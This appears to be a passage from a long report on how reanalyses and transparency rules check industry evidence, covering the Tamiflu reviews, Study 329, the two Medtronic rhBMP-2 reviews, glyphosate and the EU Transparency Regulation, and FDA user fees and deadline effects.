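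The pneumonia results show why the reviewers needed such long documents, since a journal table headed "pneumonia" would not have shown how cases were diagnosed or recorded. Investigators reported one fewer case for every 100 adults treated, an apparently worthwhile benefit during an epidemic. But none of the study reports recorded a laboratory or other diagnostic test confirming pneumonia. In the five trials with a more detailed form for reporting it, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

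Jefferson and Heneghan (2024), in *Standing on the corner*, recall finding a letter in which the FDA had already warned Roche not to claim that Tamiflu affected complications such as pneumonia. The FDA was right to object to this promotional claim. But according to the French drug bulletin Prescrire, the EMA acknowledged in 2012 that Roche had concealed some suspected side effects of Tamiflu from regulators.

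Roche called the review's methods unclear and often inappropriate, according to Pulse's *Gold standard review casts further doubt on benefit of antivirals for flu*. Genentech, Roche's American subsidiary, complained in its *Response to Cochrane’s Review of Tamiflu Clinical Data* that the reviewers had not used the patient-level data the company had offered them, which would have allowed more precise estimates.

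In 2015 a team with funding from Roche analysed the patient-level data from nine trials in adults. Among patients with confirmed flu, symptoms ended about 25 hours sooner on Tamiflu, and 0.6 percent went to hospital, compared with 1.7 percent on placebo. Among all patients, with or without confirmed flu, symptoms ended about 18 hours sooner, close to the Cochrane figure.

The main dispute was over whom to count. Counting only people with confirmed flu makes sense because a flu drug isn't expected to cure a cold. The Cochrane team replied that the trials often confirmed flu by measuring antibodies, and that Tamiflu may reduce the body's production of them. If so, some people who had flu and took the drug would be wrongly excluded, and the confirmed cases in the drug and placebo groups would no longer be comparable. Counting everyone in the trials, as Cochrane did, is also closer to the position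 of a doctor who has to prescribe before test results arrive.

Neither analysis shows whether Tamiflu saves lives. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* notes that no randomised trials of severe outcomes were available to combine, while observational studies consistently suggest fewer deaths among severely ill patients given the drug. A Lancet editorial, listed in CEBM's *Tamiflu as a treatment for influenza*, argued that these findings don't conflict because they concern different patients. That may be right, but doctors in observational studies choose who gets the drug, and the patients they choose may have been more likely to survive anyway.

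Regulators kept Tamiflu on the market. In 2017 the World Health Organization moved it from the core to the complementary section of its essential medicines list.

### Study 329

Study 329 tested paroxetine (Paxil) in 275 depressed adolescents, who took paroxetine, an older antidepressant called imipramine, or a placebo for eight weeks. The journal article, published in 2001, praised paroxetine although the drug had failed on all eight planned outcomes. According to *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors*, a writer at a medical communications company produced every draft of the article from a summary of the drug company's study report, with limited input from the named authors. The drug company then sent the article to doctors who were prescribing paroxetine to adolescents, a use that had not been approved.

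Lawsuits later brought to light the company documents that revealed these failures. On efficacy, then, the company's own file contradicted the article.

In 2015 Joanna Le Noury and colleagues published a full reanalysis in the BMJ. They accessed participant data through a secure system run by the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline. Scores on the main depression scale fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine, 9.0 on imipramine and 9.1 on placebo, differences well within what chance could produce.

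The harms were harder to establish because the company's coding had hidden some of them. Investigators describe what happened to a patient, someone translates the description into a standard term, and the tables count only the terms. *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD) within the Context of the Trial Reporting* explains that the new team used the original case report forms, on which investigators had recorded each patient's progress, for 34 percent of participants. The team moved some events to "suicidality" from the milder categories in the study report's tables, such as "mood lability". It concluded that the trial had shown neither efficacy nor safety.

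The original authors rejected the criticism. They said they had chosen their additional outcomes before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug, and that their article was reasonable by the standards of 2001. They also questioned the new team's impartiality, since some of its members had worked for people suing GlaxoSmithKline. The company said the new team's findings agreed with warnings that had been on the drug's label for over a decade.

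The conflict of interest is a fair concern about the harms findings, because deciding whether a vague note describes suicidal behaviour takes judgement. It matters little for efficacy, because the planned outcomes had failed in the company's own analysis. Even if the extra outcomes were chosen before the results were known, the original paper should have stated clearly that the planned ones had failed.

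Regulators had acted long before 2015. In 2003 Britain's regulator told doctors not to give paroxetine to depressed patients under 18, and in 2004 the FDA ordered all antidepressants to carry its strongest type of warning, about suicidal thoughts and behaviour in young people. In 2002, however, FDA staff had recognised that the company's trials in young patients had failed, but the agency agreed that the label did not need to describe them, which left doctors with only the article.

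Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) note in *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder* that reanalyses have exposed serious reporting problems in influential trials. They based their comparison on results they could verify at the source and tested how much older trials with poor data affected their estimates.

### Two teams with Medtronic's data

The protein rhBMP-2 makes bone grow. Surgeons use it in spinal fusion, which joins vertebrae together, as an alternative to bone from the patient's hip. The FDA approved Medtronic's version, Infuse, in 2002. In 2011 Eugene Carragee and colleagues carried out a different kind of test, comparing 13 company-funded articles on rhBMP-2 with FDA documents and other data. The articles reported no complications attributed to the protein among the 780 patients who received it, but the FDA documents described several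 kinds.

Medtronic responded by giving Yale University its participant data and about $2.5 million to arrange an independent assessment. Yale hired teams at the University of York and Oregon Health & Science University. They worked separately on the same confidential data, and both published their results in 2013. Anthropic has since shown openness like Medtronic's, on a smaller scale, to the AI evaluator METR.

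| | York | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Did the bones fuse more often? | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Similar to a bone graft |
| Did patients benefit? | Slightly less pain, too little to matter | No proven advantage |
| Relative risk of cancer | 1.98 (0.86 to 4.54) | 3.45 (1.98 to 6.00) at two years |

The ranges in brackets are 95 percent confidence intervals. York's range includes 1, the value that means no extra risk, and the team called the evidence on cancer inconclusive. Oregon reported an increased risk but warned that cancers were rare and of many types. With so few cases, small choices about which trials to include and how long to follow patients can change the result.

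Even so, neither team found a benefit that patients would be likely to notice, and neither could rule out a higher risk of cancer. But their emphasis differed. A surgeon could conclude from York's report that the protein succeeds in growing bone, while Oregon's report said it was hard to identify clear reasons to use it at all. Oregon's report also said that the early journal articles had misrepresented the product's benefits and harms.

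The FDA's earlier documents were sounder than those articles, and the agency had taken some action before either team reported. In 2008 it warned of dangerous swelling when surgeons used the protein in the neck, a use it had not approved. In 2011 it declined to approve a higher-dose version after concerns about cancer. Infuse stayed on the market after the two reviews.

If Yale had hired only one team, readers would probably have taken that team's emphasis as the only reasonable reading of the data. Two separate reviews cost more, but they let outsiders see which conclusions depend on who did the analysis.

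### How often a reanalysis changes the conclusion

These cases became famous because something was wrong, so they are a poor guide to how often a reanalysis would change the conclusions of an ordinary trial. In 2014 Shanil Ebrahim and colleagues looked for every published reanalysis of a randomised trial that used the original patient data, and found only 37. Of these, 13 (35 percent) led to a different conclusion about which patients doctors should treat.

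Of the 13 reanalyses that reached a different conclusion, nine suggested treating more patients, three suggested treating different ones, and only one suggested treating fewer. People who had worked on the original trials were involved in most of the reanalyses, and only five of the 37 came from entirely independent teams. Investigators who return to their own data may be looking for further uses of a treatment. Journal editors may also be more interested in a reanalysis that changes something. The 35 percent figure therefore can't be used to estimate how many published trials are wrong.

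*Data-sharing and re-analysis for main studies assessed by the European Medicines Agency* is a better guide because it used a random sample of 62 main trials behind medicines that the EU approved from 2017 to 2019. The researchers requested participant data for all 62 but received it for only ten, after a median wait of 253 days. One researcher then reanalysed each trial from its protocol and data without seeing the study report, and two others compared the results with the EMA's public assessment. In all ten trials, the reanalysis supported the original conclusion.

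This result is encouraging for anyone who relies on the EMA's public reports, but it is not conclusive. The companies that share data may be those whose results are most likely to hold up, and we don't know what the other 52 trials would show. Still, the result fits the older cases, in which regulators usually had the main efficacy result right. Studies that use existing patient records may be less likely to hold up. *Assessing the reproducibility of American College of Surgeons National Surgical Quality Improvement* repeated 11 registry-based studies of joint replacement, and the conclusions of seven changed. Researchers who use a registry can often choose their analysis after the data exist, while regulators expect companies to fix theirs in advance.

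Recalculation can also confirm a result that depends on trials that should not have been included, and better access to data won't change that. *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem* (2025) examined 4,095 meta-analyses, each of which combined several trials and included at least one that was later retracted. The researchers could reproduce 95.3 percent of the original results exactly, but when they removed the retracted trials, about 16 percent of the results gained or lost statistical significance. This limit of recalculation is one reason regulators also inspect trial sites.

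### Which documents the checks needed

The FDA's reviews of the antidepressants were enough to check completeness, because they covered the failed trials as well as the successful ones. They also named each trial's planned outcome, which was enough for much of the check on faithfulness. But Irving Kirsch and colleagues found in a 2008 analysis, quoted by Eyding and colleagues, that the FDA's public material did not report the average improvement for nine trials in which the drug had failed to beat placebo. For sertraline, the missing figures covered 38 percent of trial patients. The European reviews of reboxetine were not public, and IQWiG could check completeness only after Pfizer cooperated.

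Checking whether published accounts of the Tamiflu trials matched the data required the study reports, because only they showed how investigators had diagnosed pneumonia. For Study 329, the protocol and the company's report were enough to show that the article had misrepresented the efficacy results.

The calculations in the Medtronic reviews and the sample of EMA trials required participant data. Counting the harms in Study 329 also required the original case report forms, because a dataset that records a harm under the wrong term will produce the wrong count. A regulator's review is therefore a fairly good guide to whether a drug beat placebo, but a weaker guide to rare or badly coded harms.

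None of the teams ran a new trial. A new trial could still settle some questions they left open, such as whether Tamiflu prevents deaths in severely ill patients, but it would need a very large number of patients, and doctors willing to give half of them a placebo.

Some questions were matters of judgement, which further documents did not settle. European regulators and IQWiG had most of the same reboxetine trials but disagreed about whether a small average benefit justified the side effects. York and Oregon had the same data from Medtronic, and a surgeon who read both reports would still have had to weigh a possible risk of cancer against sparing a patient the operation on the hip.

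## Glyphosate and the EU's food-safety transparency reform

Glyphosate, which Monsanto introduced in 1974 as Roundup, is now the most widely used weedkiller in the world. In 2015 two public bodies disagreed about whether it causes cancer, and only one of them had read all the manufacturers' studies. The dispute led the EU to change its rules on safety files for food and pesticides, so outsiders can now read a company's studies before officials have finished assessing them.

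### Two answers about cancer

The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, brought together 17 experts in March 2015. They classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans", citing limited evidence in people, sufficient evidence in animals and strong evidence that it damages genetic material. That November the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses food and pesticide risks for the EU, concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer in humans. All but one of the national experts who took part in its review agreed.

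IARC (2015) explains that its experts use only evidence that anyone can examine. For glyphosate, they included some company studies because regulators had published accounts of them. EFSA's reviewers had the full reports. They also counted five long-term animal studies that IARC had not used, two in mice and three in rats.

The extra studies explain only part of the disagreement, because the two sides also interpreted the same studies differently. In a 1983 study, kidney tumours appeared in 1 of 49 male mice given no glyphosate, and in 0 of 49, 1 of 50 and 3 of 50 mice given increasing doses. IARC's experts used a trend test, which measures whether tumours become more common as the dose rises. If glyphosate had no effect, a trend this strong would appear about 3 percent of the time. The European reviewers gave more weight to comparing each dosed group with the undosed mice, and a difference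 between three tumours and one could easily be chance. They also thought that tumours at very high doses were weak evidence, and that results across the mouse studies were inconsistent.

Both approaches are defensible. A trend test is better at detecting a rare tumour, but reviewers who test many types of tumour in many studies will find some trends by chance. The confidential studies did not clearly favour EFSA either. Scientists from IARC's group later pointed out that two of the unpublished mouse studies also had significant trends for kidney tumours, although the European reviewers had rejected one of those studies because the mice probably had a virus.

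EFSA and IARC had the same evidence from human studies, as EFSA told its critics. Several studies that compared patients with healthy people had found a link between glyphosate and non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, but a study of more than 50,000 American farmers and pesticide applicators had not. EFSA's experts trusted the large study more, while IARC's thought it had followed people for too short a time. A longer follow-up, published in 2018, again found no link.

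EFSA's experts rejected the cancer hazard itself, so the difference between hazard and risk can't account for their disagreement with IARC, although people often cite it. A substance is a hazard if it can cause cancer at some dose, and the risk is the chance that it will do so at the doses people encounter. IARC assesses only hazards, whereas EFSA also proposed an acceptable daily intake of 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, or 35 milligrams for a 70-kilogram person. The distinction matters to shoppers because a hazard may pose hardly any risk at the traces found in food.

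EFSA (2015) gave a different main reason. The EU had assessed glyphosate alone, while IARC had also considered weedkillers as sold, which contain other chemicals that may be more harmful. IARC replied that it had found strong evidence of genetic damage from pure glyphosate as well.

### How the files became a political issue

Outsiders could retrace IARC's reasoning but not the EU's. German officials had written the first assessment for EFSA, and scientists who had worked with IARC complained that almost all the references in the public version were blacked out, even those to published articles. In 2016 the manufacturers opened a reading room in Brussels where visitors could read the studies but not copy them, so anyone who wanted to rerun the tumour statistics would have had to write the numbers down by hand.

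Late that year EFSA gave raw data from the studies to a group of Green members of the European Parliament. Christopher Portier, an American biostatistician, analysed the data and in May 2017 reported eight significant increases in tumours that, in Portier's view, the European agencies had overlooked. The agencies stood by their conclusion. Portier had advised both IARC's experts and a law firm involved in glyphosate lawsuits, which is a fair reason for caution, but others with the data could check the same counts.

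Also in 2017, American lawsuits by people with non-Hodgkin lymphoma made internal Monsanto documents public. Some suggested that the company's staff had helped write articles that academics then published under their own names. That October, campaigners submitted a European citizens' initiative, a petition that the European Commission must answer if it has a million valid signatures. They wanted a ban on glyphosate, and they wanted the EU to base pesticide approvals on published studies commissioned by public authorities, not companies.

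The Commission refused the ban and kept the rule that companies must prove their products safe at their own expense, but it promised more openness. The Commission's *Reinforcing trust in scientific studies on food products* traces the new law to this reply and to a wider review of food law. The Commission proposed the law in April 2018, and the European Parliament and the member states adopted it in June 2019.

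During negotiations on the reform, two Austrian researchers, Stefan Weber and Helmut Burtscher, compared the German assessment of glyphosate with the manufacturers' application. They found that officials had taken about half the text of the chapters on published health studies from the application without saying so. Germany's risk assessment institute replied that assessors normally keep an applicant's wording if they have checked it and agree with it. That saves time, but a regulator's review is useful to outsiders largely because the company didn't write it. Readers of those chapters couldn't tell which judgements the officials had reached themselves.

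### Tweedale and Hautala

The EU's access law protects companies' commercial interests, but it makes an exception for information about emissions into the environment. De Bandt's *EFSA’s decisions refusing access to the toxicity and carcinogenicity studies* explains that the law presumes an overriding public interest in releasing this information, so commercial interests cannot block disclosure.

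Two groups of requests for glyphosate studies tested this exception. In 2014 Anthony Tweedale asked EFSA for two toxicity studies that were central to setting the acceptable daily intake. Heidi Hautala and three other Green members of the European Parliament later asked for the methods, results and discussion sections of 12 unpublished cancer studies (Burchi, 2019, *European Court Annuls Prior Judgments to Protect Testing Information Related to Glyphosate*). EFSA refused, arguing that the studies did not concern emissions and that outsiders didn't need the withheld sections to check its assessment.

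The General Court annulled both refusals on 7 March 2019. Farmers spray glyphosate into the environment on purpose, so the judges did not regard its emissions as hypothetical. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on both rulings (2019), the public has an interest in knowing how emissions could affect the environment as well as what they contain. Cancer studies therefore fell within the exception.

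This reasoning helps people who want pesticide studies much more than people who want data on a drug or a sweetener. It also does little to reduce delays. Hautala and the others filed their case in May 2017, and by the time they won, the EU had already renewed glyphosate's approval for five years.

### What the new law requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1381* (2019), usually called the Transparency Regulation, has applied since 27 March 2021. It covers applications that EFSA assesses, including those for pesticides, food additives and genetically modified crops.

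| Rule | Checks it helps with |
|---|---|
| Companies tell EFSA about each study they commission for an application | Completeness |
| EFSA publishes the submitted studies early | Faithfulness, calculation |
| Companies can keep only certain kinds of information confidential | Faithfulness, calculation |
| Anyone can comment and point to other evidence | Completeness, judgement |
| The Commission can ask EFSA to commission a study | New test |

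The notification rule is the most original part of the reform. A company must promptly give EFSA the title and scope of a study, the name of the laboratory, and the start and planned finish dates. Laboratories in the EU must separately report the same studies, so EFSA can compare the two lists. If an application relies on an unreported study or leaves out a reported one, EFSA treats the application as invalid unless the company has a good reason. The company can supply what is missing and resubmit, but EFSA then waits six months before considering the application again. If EFSA discovers the omission during its assessment, it pauses the assessment until six months after the company has sent all the data.

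Before the reform, companies had left studies out of their submissions to EU regulators. In 2023 Axel Mie and Christina Rudén, researchers in Stockholm, looked at 35 studies of whether pesticides harm the developing brain that companies had given to American regulators, and found that the companies had not disclosed nine of them to the EU authorities. To leave out a study under the new rule, a company would have to hide it from the start and persuade any EU laboratory involved to break the law too.

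The rule still has gaps. Laboratories outside the EU have to report studies only if their country has agreed to it. EFSA publishes the notifications only after it has received an application and decided which parts of the studies to disclose. If a company tests a new additive, gets alarming results and never applies, the public doesn't learn about the tests, even though other companies may be working on similar chemicals. A notification also doesn't have to state which result matters most or how the company will analyse it. In Study 329, that kind of information showed that the article about paroxetine was misleading. It may matter less here, because animal tests usually follow international guidelines that fix what the laboratory measures, but the dispute over the mice shows how much can depend on the choice of statistical test.

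EFSA publishes the studies as soon as it considers an application valid, in a form that readers can download and search. Drug regulators in Europe and Canada generally wait until after their decision. The food rules can also allow more recalculation than the drug rules. Reports of animal tests normally list the results for each animal, which don't have to be withheld for medical privacy, so outsiders can often redo the statistics from the published report. Publication doesn't permit rivals to use the data in breach of intellectual property or data exclusivity rules.

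The law lists four kinds of information that a company may ask EFSA to keep confidential:

- how it makes the product
- its commercial links with producers or importers
- its sources, market shares and business strategy
- the exact composition of the product

The company must show that disclosure could significantly harm its interests, and it cannot use the first or last item to hide information relevant to safety. Laws on particular products can add items to the list. EFSA first publishes the company's redacted version, then has ten weeks to decide whether each redaction is justified. If EFSA rejects a redaction, the company can ask it to reconsider and then go to court.

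The public can comment at two points. After publishing an application, EFSA asks whether anyone knows of other relevant studies. When a company wants to renew an existing approval, EFSA also consults the public on the studies the company plans to run. A toxicologist can then object to a weak design before the laboratory starts a study that may take two years and use several hundred animals. EFSA advises the company after the consultation, but its advice isn't binding.

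EU-funded verification studies are reserved for exceptional cases with serious controversies or conflicting results, and glyphosate would qualify. In 2025 the Ramazzini Institute, an Italian research body, reported more tumours in rats that had received glyphosate from before birth, including some at the EU's acceptable daily intake. Regulators have questioned the institute's tumour diagnoses in earlier studies of other chemicals. Having another laboratory repeat the study, with the analysis fixed in advance, would be more informative than further argument about the old mouse studies.

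### The rules in practice

By 15 October 2021, less than seven months after the rules took effect, EFSA had received 1,699 notifications of studies for new applications, along with 85 applications. EFSA (2021) called this a positive outcome but admitted that it had needed workarounds for start-up problems. In 2025 EFSA issued 518 confidentiality decisions, about as many as the year before, and said in its annual report that changes and extra staff since 2023 had stabilised the process (EFSA, 2026). The number of decisions doesn't show how much text companies wanted to remove or how often EFSA let them.

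A published study can still be unreliable if the laboratory did poor work. EFSA therefore has national authorities audit a sample of submitted studies for good laboratory practice, a standard for how laboratories run tests and keep records. Auditors had finished 17 audits by the end of 2025, and in one they could not confirm that the study met the standard. Seventeen audits are too few to estimate how often this happens, but that one case is a reason to keep checking.

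Industry complains mainly about the work and the delay. In Euroseeds' *Urgent Action for a More Efficient EU Risk Assessment* (2025), 24 food, feed and farming organisations asked the Commission to review the Transparency Regulation and reduce its administrative burden. Food Ingredients First's *EC evaluates European Food Safety Authority to boost specialty food ingredient sector* reports that makers of specialty ingredients want simpler confidentiality procedures.

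In 2025 EFSA adopted 69 percent of its pesticide assessments on time, compared with 92 percent for other products. The transparency rules apply to both groups, so they alone are unlikely to explain the difference. EFSA blames the delays on poor applications, which force it to stop the clock and ask for more data, and on a shortage of pesticide assessors at EFSA and in the member states. At EFSA's June 2026 board meeting, members again asked for faster work on pesticides.

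Consumer groups worry that the drive for speed will go too far. The Commission proposed a package of simpler food safety rules in December 2025, and BEUC's *Key Points for Consumers* (2026) warns that simplification must not weaken transparency or the assessment of pesticides. The package would change the pesticide law, but the general food law, which contains the main transparency rules, isn't among the ten laws to be amended that are listed in the title of the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025).

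The Transparency Regulation also required the Commission to evaluate EFSA by 28 March 2026. The Commission has to consider whether companies should have a separate appeal board for confidentiality decisions, and whether advising applicants takes EFSA staff away from work in the public interest. In January 2026, EFSA still expected the evaluation to be finished that year (*Programming Document 2026-2028*, 2026).

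The new rules mostly did not cover glyphosate's own renewal, because the manufacturers had applied for it in 2019. This time four countries prepared the first assessment. In July 2023 EFSA found no critical area of concern, though it listed several data gaps, including incomplete information about residues in people's diets. The member states twice failed to reach the required majority for or against renewal. The Commission then renewed the approval for ten years, until December 2033.

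### The review that Monsanto helped write

In November 2025 *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* retracted a 2000 review by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, which concluded that glyphosate posed no health risk to people at typical exposures. The review was a public summary of confidential evidence. Its conclusions about cancer relied solely on unpublished Monsanto studies, according to the retraction notice quoted in U.S. Right to Know's *Landmark glyphosate safety study retracted for Monsanto ghostwriting, other ethics problems*. The journal's editor, Martin van den Berg, wrote that Monsanto employees may have helped write the article without acknowledgement, and that the company may have paid the authors.

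The evidence came from the American lawsuits. In a February 2015 email, a Monsanto employee suggested saving money on a new review by having the company write it, while outside experts "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". California Insider's *Journal retracts paper often cited in saying Roundup ingredient glyphosate is safe* reports that the employee added that the company had handled the 2000 article the same way.

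These documents had been public since 2017, but the researchers who asked the journal in July 2025 to retract the article believe they were the first to ask. According to the Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*, New Zealand's health service had cited the article as evidence of glyphosate's low acute toxicity as recently as 2024. The US Environmental Protection Agency told The New Lede that its next assessment would not rely on the article (*Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study*, 2025).

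Some toxicologists want the journal to reverse the retraction (Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues, 2026, *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*). The retraction doesn't prove that glyphosate causes cancer or that Monsanto's studies were wrong, and EFSA's reviewers had assessed original study reports instead of relying on the article's summary of them. Publishing those reports early would have let readers check whether the article described them accurately, but it would not have revealed who wrote the article. That became known only because people sued Monsanto and obtained its emails.

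## Who reviews the files and who pays them

EFSA blames some of its delays on a shortage of pesticide assessors. A regulator with too few people who understand a file can review it badly even if the file is complete and honest. According to FDA's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025*, the agency's staff spend an average of 7,849 hours on each application for a new drug molecule or a biologic, almost a year's work for four people. The companies whose drugs are under review pay for most of that work.

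### What the companies pay for

For decades, critics of the FDA complained more about how long it took to approve drugs than about its rejections. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA). Companies agreed to pay user fees, and the FDA agreed to hire more reviewers and work to deadlines. Congress has to renew the arrangement every five years and has done so six times.

For the year that began in October 2026, a company pays the FDA $4,600,753 to submit an application with clinical data, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. It also pays $416,857 a year for each eligible product already approved. The application fee is due on submission, so a company pays the same whether the FDA approves or rejects the drug. Many applicants pay nothing, mainly because their drug treats a rare disease or because they are small companies applying for the first time.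 In the 2025 financial year, companies paid the fee for the equivalent of 68 full applications and did not pay it for 51.

In return for the fees drug companies pay, the FDA aims to meet its ten-month and six-month review deadlines for 90 percent of applications. It can meet a deadline by either approving or rejecting the application.

Fees paid for about half of the FDA's new drug reviews in 2008. In 2025 they paid for 77 percent, or $1.36 billion of the $1.76 billion the agency spent on the programme, according to the FDA's *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. Fees make up about half the budget of the whole agency, which also regulates food and tobacco.

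The EMA depends even more on fees, which provide roughly nine-tenths of its income, and it passes part of the money to the national agencies whose staff assess the drugs. But EU legislation sets the fees, and the EMA does not negotiate performance goals with companies every five years. Its committee has 210 days for a standard assessment, not counting the time a company takes to answer questions. The share of a regulator's budget that comes from industry is therefore a poor measure of industry's influence, which also depends on who sets the fees and performance goals.

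### Negotiating the terms

In the United States, the FDA and representatives of the drug industry negotiate a "commitment letter" that lists the agency's goals for the next five years. The current law expires in September 2027, and the FDA can't keep collecting user fees without a new one. American Action Forum's *PDUFA VIII* reports that technical talks on the next agreement had ended by 15 May 2026. The FDA published the proposed letter in August, took comments until 16 October, and has to send its recommendations to Congress by 15 January 2027. In November a senior FDA official said the midterm elections were unlikely to affect renewal, according to RAPS's *FDA official expects user fee reauthorization despite midterm shakeup*.

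The FDA meets separately with industry and with patient and consumer groups, and publishes minutes of both sets of talks. At a meeting after the industry negotiations had closed, the patient and consumer groups asked whether the agency would publish its recommended changes to the law as well as the letter. The minutes record only that the FDA would consider the request.

The proposed agreement would cut the programme's base revenue by about $48 million, mostly through administrative savings, according to *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward* (2026), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump. Companies would get half off the application fee for running an early trial in the United States that began after 1 October 2027. That discount is unrelated to the cost of reviewing a drug, and shows how easily a fee agreement can be used for other aims.

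The letter also provides for an outside contractor to study first reviews of applications and recommend ways to reduce missed deadlines and rejections, which the FDA calls complete response letters. Business groups support this. In *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce complains that the FDA sends too many of these letters about "ultimately approvable applications", often because of problems at a factory. Earlier meetings about factories could well prevent some of these rejections. But an application may be ultimately approvable only because the FDA rejected it first and the company then fixed the problem. A goal of fewer rejections is safe when companies meet it by sending better applications, but it could also lead reviewers to object less, which would be dangerous.

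### Whether the money buys leniency

The FDA pools the user fees that drug companies pay and can spend them on any eligible review work. AgencyIQ's *Following layoffs, the future of FDA's user fee programs* explains that the agency doesn't hire people to review particular applications. The simplest charge against user fees, that an agency paid by drug companies will approve their drugs, is therefore unlikely to hold for any single application.

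Approving more drugs wouldn't make the agency richer either. The law fixes a revenue target, and the FDA then sets its fees to reach it. About 80 percent of the planned revenue comes from annual fees on approved products, so if more products were on the market, the fee for each one would be a little lower.

The industry has more power when it acts together, because the FDA would lose most of its review budget if the programme lapsed. In the negotiations, the industry has mostly asked for faster decisions, more meetings and fewer surprises. RAPS quotes minutes in which companies proposed that an outside assessment also cover when the FDA sends its comments on drug labels. Requests like this affect how reviewers spend their time, which is very different from buying an approval.

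Fees have coincided with more staff and faster reviews. The FDA's drug centre grew from 1,041 employees in 1981 to 2,395 in 2005, though some of that growth came before the fees. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The Chamber of Commerce gives current median review times of 12 months for standard applications and 8 for priority ones. It also says that about 70 percent of new medicines now reach the American market first, whereas before the fees 70 percent were approved elsewhere first. The Chamber credits the fees for all of this, which overstates their effect because companies and regulators made many other changes over those 30 years, but the extra reviewers very likely made some difference.

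A fairer test of leniency would compare applications for which companies paid the fee with those that were exempt. The results would still be hard to interpret, because most exempt drugs treat rare diseases, for which the FDA often accepts smaller trials.

### Approvals just before the deadline

The worry about deadlines has better support. In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and two colleagues reported that 14 percent of drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had serious safety problems, compared with 3 percent of other drugs. They counted a drug if the FDA had withdrawn it or given it a black-box warning, the agency's strongest kind.

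The FDA said it could not replicate these numbers. Douglas Throckmorton, a senior official, also said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. Carpenter admitted missing "four or five" black-box warnings but said the FDA had "missed a whole bunch" as well. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected result: 15 percent of 88 drugs approved near the deadline had problems, compared with 5 percent of 226 others. Those percentages amount to about 13 and 11 drugs, so a few disputed warnings could noticeably change the result. The two sides also seem to have defined "near the deadline" differently, since 88 is only about 28 percent of the 314 drugs.

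Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, first examined when the FDA approved 1,034 drugs between 1950 and 2008. For each month of a review, they estimated how likely the agency was to approve a drug that it had not yet approved. Under the six-month deadline for priority drugs, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and twelve times as likely as in the eighth. Approvals showed no such peak before the fees were introduced. For standard drugs, approvals peaked in the twelfth month when the deadline was twelve months, and in the tenth after it moved to ten, although that peak was less sharp.

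They then compared the safety records of 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. The odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline as for drugs approved at other times. The odds of withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. They adjusted for the disease, the year of submission, priority status, the number of existing drugs for the disease and the company's experience.

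Carpenter and colleagues think the harm may happen in the final weeks, when the FDA and the company settle the label and the plans for managing risks. A missed deadline is obvious immediately and may hurt the agency's funding, whereas a bad decision may go unnoticed for years. If this explanation is right, some of the later warnings belonged on the original label, and the FDA's mistake was rushing the wording, not approving a drug it should have refused.

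In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied that the 2012 analysis contained clear data errors and left out obvious explanations. With corrected data and more controls, they found no robust or statistically significant link between deadlines and safety problems. Their corrections could still be right even though Nardinelli was an FDA economist defending the agency's record.

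The shift in timing is convincing because the peak moved when the deadline did. The link with safety is much weaker. Reviewers probably spend longest on drugs with worrying side effects, so those drugs would tend to be undecided at the deadline and to cause safety problems later, even if nobody rushed. Statistical controls can't fully capture how worried the reviewers were. Even a real effect wouldn't settle whether the deadlines are a bad idea, since patients also benefit from getting good drugs sooner, as Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge.

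The FDA has since gained more time for reviews. For new active ingredients, the review period now starts only after the 60-day completeness check, and the agency can extend it by three months if the company sends major new material. The proposed agreement would add a one-time extension at the agency's discretion, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). This extension is a sensible response to Carpenter's worry if managers are willing to use it for difficult drugs.

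Regulators can face pressure to hurry from sources other than user fees. Under a pilot programme of national priority vouchers, the FDA set out to review some drugs in one or two months. Public Citizen called these timelines "unnecessarily and dangerously short" and objected that political appointees were involved in the reviews. Replacing all user fees with public money would not have prevented this.

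### Later employment

Reviewers may also have a personal reason to please companies, because many will want to work for one. In 2016 Jeffrey Bien and Vinay Prasad traced the careers of FDA doctors who had reviewed drugs for cancer and blood disorders, and found that more than half of those who had left the agency were working or consulting for the industry.

This doesn't show that the reviewers had gone easy on anyone. A company may hire a former reviewer for knowing what the FDA will object to, or for a reputation for spotting weak evidence. But a reviewer who hopes for a job offer has a conflict of interest regardless of how the agency is funded or how long the review takes. This conflict also calls for different remedies, namely better pay and rules on which companies former staff may work for and how soon.

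### After the 2025 cuts

In March 2025 the Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would cut about 3,500 FDA jobs, and layoff notices went out on 1 April. The department said drug reviewers and inspectors would keep their jobs, but reviewers depend on other staff, and the FDA also had trouble hiring.

| FDA drug-review programme | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Total staff-years | 5,001 | 5,153 |
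| Staff-years in the drug centre | 3,528 | 3,487 |
| Staff-years in the drug centre's Office of New Drugs | 1,334 | 1,313 |
| New staff hired under the fee agreement | 100 | 24 |
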